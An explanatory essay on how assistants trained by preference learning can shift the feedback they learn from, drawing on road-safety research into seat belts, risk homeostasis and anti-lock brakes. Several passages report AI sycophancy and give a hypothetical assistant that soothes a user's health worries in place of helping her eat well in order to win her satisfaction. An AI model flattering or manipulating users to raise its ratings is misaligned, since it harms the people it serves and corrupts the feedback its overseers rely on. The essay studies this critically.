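# Learning preferences from people whose behaviour the AI changes

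## How an assistant comes to shape the feedback it learns from

Preference learning methods infer what people want from their ratings, comparisons or choices, and train a system to provide it. They are the standard way of turning a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, into an assistant that people find helpful. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference learning assumes that what people want is fixed, and that more feedback therefore gives a better estimate of it. But people who use an assistant every day may change in response to it. If they do, the next batch of feedback will partly reflect how the last released version changed them.

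### From ratings to a trained assistant

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. Ideal answers are expensive to write, and for a quality such as tone there may be no single right answer. So the developers ask people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is easier than writing one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer.

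From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a model that they train on human feedback to score outputs. Usually it is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

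If answers A and B have equal scores, the model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. If people pick A over B three times in four, for example, the best-fitting lead is about 1.1. Only the difference between scores affects the predictions, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank two answers but cannot show whether people thought both were good or both were dreadful.

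The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the assistant departs from its starting version. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and optimising hard against it tends to produce answers that it overrates.

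Developers have different ways of using people's choices to change an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes methods that adjust the assistant directly on the preference data, without a reward model. Large developers also combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company tries to reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further signal.

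### Where the loop closes

The procedure becomes a loop because developers repeat it. They do so because comparisons of an old assistant's answers include few answers as good as the new one's, so the reward model has the least data about answers of the quality the new assistant has reached. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed having people compare fresh answers from the newest assistant, mixing these comparisons with the old ones, and retraining both the reward model and the assistant. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes such rounds as weekly, but some are now much more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor gives users a version of its coding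 model, turns their reactions into rewards, retrains the model, checks that nothing important has got worse and releases the result, as often as every five hours.

The people giving the feedback have changed too. Crowdworkers compare answers because somebody pays them to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked at Meta with a signal from ordinary users, the heart that a user can attach to a chatbot's message. Users do this for roughly 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and then trained an assistant partly on its predictions. In a live test the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Their case for the switch is a fair one, since annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not want what users want. Still, the users are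 the people whom the assistant has had the most opportunity to change. (Annotators are hardly a pristine population either; presumably many of them use chat assistants at home.)

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing training methods represent a person's preferences by a single, fixed reward function. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that r(A) depends only on the question and the answer. Suppose that people at first prefer a validating reply to a challenging one three times in four, a lead of 1.1 as before. After some months with the assistant, they prefer the validating reply nine times in ten. The best-fitting lead has doubled to 2.2, although the replies haven't changed, and the data doesn't show how much of the preference people already had and how much the assistant added. Developers who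 retrain on these comparisons are therefore training the assistant partly on its own influence on people.

Performative prediction is the general theory of models whose deployment changes the data they have to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday examples in *Performative Prediction*. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a route draws drivers to it, which makes the traffic heavier. So a prediction can make itself more or less accurate. They also distinguish two ways for a model to do well: learning what people are like, and steering them towards something that suits the model better. An assistant's ratings can likewise rise because it gives people what they want, or because their preferences have shifted towards what it already provides.

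### Four changes that can lie behind changed feedback

If users start to rate validating replies more highly after a release, that does not by itself show that they now want more validation. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) surveys mathematical models of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show. It distinguishes a system's effects on what viewers like, on whether they stay, and on how they decide to act. Effects on beliefs should be considered separately too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mental states about what the world is like from those about what it ought to be like, and a shift in either can alter what a person chooses.

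An assistant may change what people do without changing what they want. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with invented numbers. Users ask one of two models to draft a routine email, such as one rescheduling a meeting. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but one writes excellent drafts far more often. A user who gets an excellent draft then asks for help with something delicate, such as a message raising a concern about the team's direction. The better model therefore faces harder requests in the second round, and although it does at least as well on each type of request, its success rate over both rounds is 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker model. The user may have wanted help with the delicate message all along. Users can also adjust their behaviour to influence the algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) calls users "strategic"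 if their behaviour depends on what they think the algorithm will do with it.

A change in a person's beliefs can shift their feedback in the same way. Suppose a job applicant gives high ratings to an assistant's praise for a cover letter, assuming that praise means the letter is good. The applicant then notices that the assistant praises every letter and starts giving lower ratings, but still wants a letter that gets an interview. Thumbs-up data don't measure beliefs separately, but researchers can do so by asking about them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people how supportive, judgmental and discreet they expected a human or an AI listener to be, and how good they expected its advice to be. They asked separately which listener people would choose.

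Preference shift proper is a change in what a person wants. Someone might once have enjoyed having a friend criticise their plans, but no longer care for it after a year of agreeable replies from an assistant. Their beliefs have not changed, since they know as well as ever that the criticism improves the plans, and they are not rating replies strategically.

Finally, the average preference may change because some users leave. Suppose half of 100 users want 10% of replies to validate them and the other half want 50%, for an average of 30%. The assistant validates often, and 25 of the users who wanted little validation find it insipid and leave. The remaining 75 want 37% on average, though none of them has changed. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this process. The worse a system serves people, the fewer of them stay, and the next round of training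 data comes from those who remain. The same problem can affect hearts. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it means that users who give more hearts are more likely to stay and keep giving feedback.

These changes overlap. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences often follow behaviour, so someone who takes personal problems to an assistant because it is convenient may end up preferring it to a friend. Carroll and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to maximise her later satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up content with a poor diet. She may have come to believe that the food is harmless,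 or she may have stopped minding that it isn't. Carroll and colleagues do not need to decide between these explanations, because their notion of a "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they ask which of Alice's successive evaluations should count. But a developer looking at a shift in ratings needs to know its cause, because different causes need different remedies. If Alice has a false belief about food, the assistant can correct it, but correcting beliefs would not win back a user who has left.

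### A running example

An assistant gives advice on personal matters. Its developers can adjust only the share of its replies that validate the user, and the rest challenge them. A user's preference is the share they would choose.

People who have never had any validation from the assistant prefer 30% on average. Exposure means how much of a given kind of assistant behaviour a user has received, which in this case is the validating share of the replies they have had. Each 10 points of exposure moves the average preference up by 5 points:

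average preference = 30 + 0.5 × exposure

The 0.5 is the response slope, which is how far users' average preference moves for each unit of change in what the assistant gives them. Suppose the developers survey people who are new to the assistant and set the assistant to the 30% they ask for. When the developers later survey their users, the users ask for 45%, and both surveys are accurate.

A slope of zero would give the fixed preferences that standard training methods assume. A negative slope would mean that people tire of validation as they get more of it, and the models in Dean and colleagues' survey include drift away from the recommended content as well as drift towards it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, work with a more elaborate version, in which preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output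 in every round:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

Here β is the speed of adaptation. If the developers left such a model unchanged for long enough, its users would come to want exactly what it gave them, a slope of 1. The running example assumes a weaker effect, since people in it always keep some of their original leaning. Wei and colleagues assume that people drift in this way, and the 0.5 is also made up, to keep the arithmetic easy.

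The example's choice between validation and challenge also arises in practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that participants rated the excessively agreeable replies as higher in quality. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built a validating, a neutral and a challenging assistant and had 500 people talk to all three without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the validating one. That figure isn't comparable to the 30% in the example, because it is a share of people choosing among three styles, whereas the 30% is a share of replies. Many of the 500 had also probably used chat assistants before, so their choices may already reflect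 some adaptation.

### Why look at road safety

Road safety researchers have studied for decades what people do when a system built to serve them changes their situation. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, who may then drive differently. The neutral term is behavioural adaptation, meaning any change in what people do in response to a change in the system they use. Analysts can work out how many lives a device would save if everybody drove as before, then subtract the number it did save to measure the effect of the adaptation. A developer would like a similar measurement of the response slope. Analysts have an advantage, though, because they can count road deaths regardless of what drivers have come to think of seat belts, while preference learning measures success by the judgement of the people who may have changed.

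## Estimating how far people adapt: seat belts and the dispute over risk homeostasis

Wearing a seat belt makes a front-seat occupant 40–50% less likely to die in a crash, according to estimates in Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the research. If belted drivers then drive faster, they lose part of that gain, and pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, are worse off. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much of the gain is lost, with answers ranging from none to all of it.

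### Peltzman's trade-off and Wilde's thermostat

The economist Sam Peltzman, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), argued that safety rules make an accident less harmful to the driver, and that drivers respond in ways that offset the benefit. In Peltzman's model, as Vrolix explains it, drivers want safety but also "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity normally means a higher chance of death. A safety device makes that increase in risk smaller, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people tend to buy more of something when its price falls. The model doesn't determine how much of the safety gain they give up this way. That depends on their tastes, and it could be a trivial share or all of it.

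Suppose 100 unbelted drivers and 20 pedestrians die each year in some region, and belts halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash. If all the drivers started wearing belts and drove as before, 50 of them would die each year. But if they had 50% more crashes of every kind, 75 would die, and half the expected gain would be lost. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 30, because belts don't protect pedestrians from the extra crashes. This is why so much of the research counts deaths among people outside the car.

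In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the "target level of risk" in the population. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes the mechanism. Drivers compare the accident risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept in return for the benefits of driving as they do. If the perceived risk is lower, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it is higher, they take more care. Together, these adjustments produce the accident rate. People notice the rate after some delay, which changes how risky driving seems to them, and they adjust again.

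Wilde's theory compares risk-taking to a thermostat. If someone opens a window in a heated house, the heating works harder until the temperature returns to its setting. The average temperature changes only if somebody adjusts the setting. In the theory, the setting is the target level of risk, so better roads and cars cannot reduce accidents for long, but rewarding drivers for a clean record might. The ILO Encyclopaedia argues by the same reasoning that if cigarettes were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many.

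The weaker idea, risk compensation, is that people offset part or all of a safety gain by taking more risk. Risk homeostasis is the theory that they keep adjusting until risk returns to the level they accept. Most researchers in the field seem to accept risk compensation but reject risk homeostasis.

### Evans's feedback parameter

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans thought that even the phrase "risk compensation" assumed too much. What an observer sees is that drivers changed their behaviour. To call the change compensation for risk is to claim to know why they did it. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Evans therefore proposed to measure the response before explaining it, with a single number f, the feedback parameter:

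actual safety change = (1 + f) × safety change expected if nobody adapted

Evans's examples cover every range of f:

- At f = 0, the measure works exactly as engineers calculated. Protective beams inside car doors must come very close to this, because most drivers don't know they are there.
- Between −1 and 0, drivers use up part of the gain. In one experiment drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. With a faster-accelerating car they had 0.50 seconds more to spare, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They kept 0.13 seconds of the extra margin, which makes f about −0.74.
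- At f = −1, the whole gain is gone. Evans puts traffic signals here, because a study of newly installed signals found different types of crash afterwards but no change in the total. (Strictly, no study can show an effect of exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some amount.)
- Below −1, the measure does harm. The standard example is the marked pedestrian crosswalk.
- Above 0, the measure works better than expected. When the United States imposed a 55 mph limit in 1974, crash rates also fell on roads whose limits had not changed. So much else changed at the time, however, that Evans does not confidently credit the limit.

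The crosswalk evidence comes from a five-year count at 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks in San Diego. Vehicles hit 177 pedestrians and killed 18 in the marked crosswalks, compared with 31 hit and 3 killed in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the number hit per user was still about twice as high there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified.

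Later studies in Vrolix's review complicate this. A comparison of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked sites in 30 American cities found no significant difference in pedestrian crashes on two-lane roads. On wider roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, marked crosswalks had more of these crashes, and the gap grew with traffic. The biggest difference was in crashes where one driver stops and a second, in the next lane, hits the pedestrian. Pedestrians may look less carefully once the first car has stopped, but the stopped car also makes it hard for the other driver and the pedestrian to see each other. So the same markings have a different f on different roads, and some of the harm may not come from people taking more risk.

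In the running example, f equals the response slope with its sign reversed. Suppose the assistant validates nobody at first, while its users want 30% validation, and the developers then raise the share to 30%. If preferences were fixed, the gap between what users want and what they get would close by 30 points. But the users come to want 45%, so the gap closes by only 15 points, and f is −0.5. With a slope of 1, f would be −1, and the gap would stay at 30 points however much validation the developers added. In other settings, f need not equal the slope with its sign reversed, because f describes an outcome and the slope describes a preference.

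### What drivers did when belts became compulsory

Peltzman tested the trade-off on American road deaths from 1947 to 1972. US rules from the mid-1960s had required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other devices. According to Vrolix, Peltzman used the earlier years to work out how deaths varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, projected what would have happened without the rules, and compared that with what did happen. The rules seemed not to have lowered the death rate, so in Evans's terms f was about −1. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and there were more accidents that only damaged property.

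Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and choice of data. Peltzman had assumed that drivers have a demand for risk, and that better protection leads them to drive more riskily to have more time to earn money. Robertson found no empirical support for this, and argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards were reducing deaths. Evans also objects that drivers could hardly see most of the new features, so they are unlikely to have responded to them much. More generally, a before-and-after record from a single country is weak evidence, because anything else that changed in the late 1960s can be mistaken for an effect of the standards.

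In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory and thinks the remaining disagreement is about the size of the response in particular cases.

Researchers also watched drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law came into force, recording their speeds, their following distances, the gaps they accepted when turning and what they did at yellow lights. They did the same in neighbouring Nova Scotia, which the law did not cover. The Newfoundland drivers showed no sign of taking more risk on any of these measures. A similar study in England had slightly more mixed results. Eight or nine months after the belt law, drivers took sharp curves more slowly than they had a year earlier. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads,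 though men did not, and neither following distances nor speeds on four-lane roads changed.

Some experiments, however, have found that people drive less cautiously when belted. Vrolix reports that people who drove go-carts first without a belt and then with one went faster with the belt. On a Dutch motorway, drivers who did not normally wear belts sped up when researchers made them buckle up, and they followed other cars more closely in the months afterwards. The motorway result deserves some weight because belt laws are meant to change the behaviour of such drivers, but these drivers knew they were taking part in an experiment.

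### The American state laws

The best test uses the different times at which American states passed their belt laws. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, collected data on belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. The belt-use data came from observers at intersections, who counted how many people in the front seats wore belts.

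Cohen and Einav estimate that a 1% rise in belt use cuts deaths among car occupants by 0.13%. In a simple comparison of these figures, occupant deaths per mile driven were 0.11% higher where belt use was 1% higher, presumably because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. When they compared each state only with itself over time, a 1% rise in use went with a 0.05% fall in deaths. But a state that sees deaths rising may campaign for belts, so for their 0.13% estimate they used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws could explain. They argued that the legislative calendar and politics, rather than the death toll, decided when a state passed its law. Laws that let police stop a car just for an unbuckled belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker ones by about 11.

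They then ran the same analysis for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how other people drive. The naive comparison again made belts look harmful, with 0.16% more of these deaths for each 1% rise in use. Some earlier studies had reported roughly this result as evidence for Peltzman. With the full correction, the estimate was a fall of 0.04%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

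The standard error is 0.12, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.20%. The data don't rule out a rise near the top of that range, which would be considerable adaptation. Cohen and Einav also found that the stricter laws went with about 9% more deaths outside the car when they related deaths directly to the laws and left out belt use. They do not explain this awkward result, which disappears in a different version of the model.

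Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022; journal version 2024) reproduced the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved to the stricter kind of law. The stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%. The weaker laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the choice of model. For people outside the car, most versions showed no effect, and the earlier 9% estimate weakened once the later years were included. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths outside the car after a state moved from the weaker law to the stricter one. The evidence that people did not adapt is therefore good, though not all of the results agree.

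Older studies did find harm to others. After Britain's belt law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8% and cyclist deaths by 13.4%, according to Vrolix, although the researchers were careful not to blame the law for the increase. Even taken at face value, such figures are far from full compensation. The United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year in Cohen and Einav's period. A 10% rise in non-occupant deaths would add 500 deaths, while an 8% fall in occupant deaths would prevent 2,800.

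### From deaths to an estimate of f

Seat belts can save fewer lives than expected because the expectation was wrong, even if drivers haven't adapted. The US government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav put the saving at 1,500 to 3,000. Entering those numbers in Evans's formula gives an f between −0.73 and −0.46, which could suggest that drivers were using up 46% to 73% of the benefit. But Cohen and Einav trace the difference to the government's calculation, which took its figure for belt use from drivers in fatal crashes rather than from ordinary traffic. Because the expected saving was wrong, f is wrong too, even if the count of deaths is accurate.

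Evans calculated how many lives belt laws should save, allowing for how much belt use really rose, how well belts work in a crash, and how the people who start wearing them differ from typical drivers. The actual fall in deaths was close to this estimate. Evans concluded that f for compulsory belts lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so a law that would save 1,000 lives if nobody adapted would actually save between 900 and 1,200. This range is Evans's judgement of what fits the evidence, not a calculated interval. It extends further above zero than below, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds a driver that crashes happen. The evidence on motorcycle helmets is similar. When American states repealed their helmet laws, deaths rose by about as much as expected from the drop in helmet use.

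### Testing risk homeostasis

Risk homeostasis implies that f is −1 in the long run for anything that leaves the target level of risk unchanged. A lasting fall in the accident rate after a purely technical improvement would therefore refute it, and belts look like such a case. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a 1985 book for the claim that belt laws had not reduced death rates, but the later American data contradict this. In Wilde's loop, people adapt gradually as they find out that the roads have become safer, so the benefit should shrink over time. Anderson and colleagues followed states over time and found the reverse. In one of their models, the stricter laws cut occupant deaths by about 4.5% in the year they took effect (not statistically significant) and by about 8% four or more years later.

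Evans had already pointed to much larger differences. Deaths per mile on some American rural roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times that of 1988. Wilde replies that deaths per mile are the wrong measure, because the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, and people use safer roads to travel further and faster. He argues that deaths per head have not fallen over the century once one allows for periods of high unemployment. Wilde has a point, since a driver who covers twice the distance in an hour at half the risk per mile is in as much danger per hour as before. But higher speeds cannot plausibly explain a tenfold difference. Also, the hourly rate and the rate per head can both stay constant only if people spend about the same time on the road from one decade to the next.

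Wilde's favourite evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, although one would expect the switch to cause many head-on collisions, and returned to their earlier level within about a year. Iceland switched in 1968 with a similar result. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with Robertson and Pless, Wilde explains that drivers were very careful until they discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

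That explanation is probably right, and it shows that people respond to the risk they perceive, sometimes by more than the danger warrants. Evans accepts the episode as a case of f below −1, in which a change that should have increased deaths reduced them. But it is poor evidence that people have a fixed target level of risk. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once drivers are used to it, so nearly any theory of driving would predict a return to about the old accident rate. Sweden's switch did not make the roads permanently safer or more dangerous, as a test of a fixed target would require.

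The deeper difficulty is that the target level of risk can change. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde shows that road deaths per head rose and fell with the economy in seven countries, and interprets this as a change in the amount of risk that people accept. He may be right, but if a change in the accident rate is the only evidence that the target has changed, no accident rate can count against the theory. Defenders can cite homeostasis if deaths stay the same after a belt law, and can claim that publicity lowered the target if deaths fall. Evans complained that the theory had become a "moving nebulous target", and compared debating it with debating whether the earth is flat. A fair test would measure the target separately from the accident rate, before the safety measure takes effect, and would fix in advance how long the adjustment may take.

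Wilde's theory predicts that programmes that reward people for avoiding accidents should work better than engineering, a prediction that doesn't depend on the accident rate alone. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety measures, which found that they generally did. This is only weak evidence for risk homeostasis, because almost any theory on which people respond to incentives would predict the same. The programmes also gave workers a reason not to report minor accidents.

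### Newer tests outside the car

During the pandemic, researchers were able to measure perceived risk as well as behaviour. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters, with and without masks, ask more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions from a metre away. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual reality experiment, 64 people chose how near to approach a character who might carry a disease, and they came 12–18% closer if the character wore a mask. Those who thought the mask protected them most reduced their distance the most, while those whose sense of the risk didn't change kept about the same distance.

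So people did adjust to the risk they perceived, much as Wilde would expect, but only partly. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment rated the risk of infection at the distances they had chosen as 36–51% lower with the mask, so even the perceived risk seems not to have returned to its old level. Aranguren and colleagues also estimated the real risk under deliberately unfavourable assumptions, with a mask that only halves the chance of infection and people who stand 15 centimetres closer because of it. The estimated risk was still lower with the mask. The curve relating distance to infection was also assumed, so this estimate shows that full compensation is unlikely but doesn't measure how much people actually compensated.

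*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023), a review of meta-analyses, describes one analysis in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated protective effect of helmets. The review does not settle whether helmets make cyclists more or less careful.

An average can also obscure differences in how far people adapt. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) matched Israel's national records of safety systems in cars to a year of speeding tickets. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets overall, but the association held only among cars that also had parking tickets, which the researchers treated as a sign of a driver prone to breaking rules. Drivers were not randomly assigned the systems, so those who had them may have differed from the start. But if the pattern is real, a small average response could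 come from a minority who respond strongly and a majority who do not respond at all.

The best estimate of f for belt laws is close to zero, even though drivers notice a belt on every trip and, on Peltzman's reasoning, had something to gain by driving faster. Neither Peltzman's trade-off nor Wilde's thermostat would have predicted that number, and a developer cannot work out a response slope just from knowing that people adapt. The developer also cannot reuse the belt estimate, because a belt makes no difference to a journey until there is a crash, whereas drivers can feel better brakes, and users can see a validating reply, every time.

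## When people can feel the change: anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

When a driver brakes hard, the wheels can lock, and a car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead whichever way the driver steers. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brake on each wheel many times a second. On most surfaces the car stops sooner, and the driver can steer while braking. A driver can discover this without crashing, by braking hard on a wet road. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks, whom Vrolix quotes, predicted that drivers with better brakes would learn the shorter stopping distance and leave only the same relative margin as before.

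### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

A German analysis of past crashes predicted that anti-lock brakes on every car would cut severe crashes by 10–15%, according to Evans. Researchers in Munich tested the brakes in everyday use by randomly assigning taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without them, and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. The random assignment is valuable because German insurers had found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, which could simply mean that riskier drivers had bought them.

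The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. The researchers also studied how the taxis were driven in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, and more often braked very hard or forced somebody to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. The researchers thought that some drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and that some overestimated what the brakes could do. In another year of records from the same company, the two groups again had similar numbers of accidents, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

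Evans's formula gives an f of −1 for the number of crashes. The actual change was about zero, so 1 + f must be zero whether the engineers expected a fall of 10% or 15%. This estimate is imprecise, because a taxi fleet has too few accidents to rule out a modest effect. If the expected fall was 10%, f would be −0.5 for a true fall of 5% and −1.5 for a true rise of 5%.

The value of f can be different for the harm crashes do than for their number. Suppose the brakes prevent 12 serious crashes that would have cost €20,000 each, but the drivers' new habits cause 12 minor ones that cost €5,000 each. The number of crashes stays the same, so f for the number is −1. But the actual saving is €180,000 instead of the expected €240,000, so f for harm is only −0.25. Evans thinks something like this happened in Munich, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented,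 and so puts f for harm between −1 and 0. The later year of records, however, showed no difference in severity between the two groups.

Researchers in Norway filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, with an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 km/h, that is about 13 metres less. Speeds did not differ, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often. Nobody had assigned the brakes at random, so differences between the drivers or the cars might explain both the shorter gaps and the lower seat belt use, though the shorter gaps fit what the Munich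 researchers saw.

A Canadian experiment on a closed course suggests that people drive faster with anti-lock brakes once they have practised using them. Of the 80 drivers, 40 had anti-lock brakes. All 40 heard an explanation of the benefits, and 20 of them also spent 30 minutes practising emergency stops. After practising, these 20 drove faster than the drivers with ordinary brakes. The 20 who only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster, although they did press the brake pedal harder.

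### American drivers on ordinary roads

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted to know whether people would behave this way outside a test track. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways. They took each reading as the vehicle drove away, so that drivers could not slow down for the equipment, and used its number plate to find out which brakes it had. Vehicles with anti-lock brakes were going 0.4 mph faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the site, the age of the vehicle and whether the road was wet. The study measured only speed, in daylight, on divided highways with a 65 mph limit, so it could not have detected the shorter gaps seen in Oslo.

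The follow-up measured more variables in far fewer people. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent identical cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months. For one of the months they disabled the anti-lock brakes by removing a fuse, and hid the dashboard light and anything else that would have shown the car had them. They told the drivers the study was about testing sensors. Speed, acceleration, following distance and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. The same instruments detected differences between younger and older drivers, so they had at least some sensitivity. But the sample was very small, and all 12 drivers had volunteered to be filmed.

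These results need not conflict with those from Munich. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes, and many who had heard of the brakes did not know what the system did. When researchers pushed a Styrofoam car into the path of drivers on a dry test track, 69% of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate the system. A commuter can therefore drive a car with anti-lock brakes for years and hardly ever feel them work. Taxi drivers who drive all day through a Bavarian winter are much more likely to learn what the brakes can do.

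### What happened across whole fleets

By the 1990s enough American cars had anti-lock brakes for researchers to compare their crashes with those of other cars. In NHTSA's first results, cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) repeated the analysis with data for 1995–2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, with a range for cars from 4% fewer to 2% more. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13% for cars, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%.

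Comparing the fall of 6–8% with the German forecast of 10–15% gives an f between about −0.6 and −0.2. This is a rough estimate, because the forecast was for severe crashes in Germany and the fall is in all crashes in the United States. For fatal crashes, f is near −1, assuming engineers expected some reduction. As with seat belts, though, a device can fall short of a forecast for reasons other than risk-taking.

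One reason is that drivers misuse the brakes. The pedal shudders when anti-lock brakes activate, and the telephone survey found that drivers often misread this, so some may lift their foot when they should keep pressing. Safety campaigners in the mid-1990s taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the early data but only 9% in the data from 1995 onwards. The timing fits the misuse explanation, though drivers also had longer to get used to the brakes. But misuse alone doesn't easily explain why the same drivers did so well at avoiding other vehicles on slippery roads, where Kahane and Dang found 37% fewer collisions in which the car's driver was at fault.

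Steering is another possible reason. With ordinary brakes, a panicking driver who turns the wheel sharply often skids straight ahead because the front wheels have locked. With anti-lock brakes, the car turns, so it may miss the obstacle but leave the road. Drivers in NHTSA's simulator and test-track experiments sometimes steered too much, but few ran off the road as a result.

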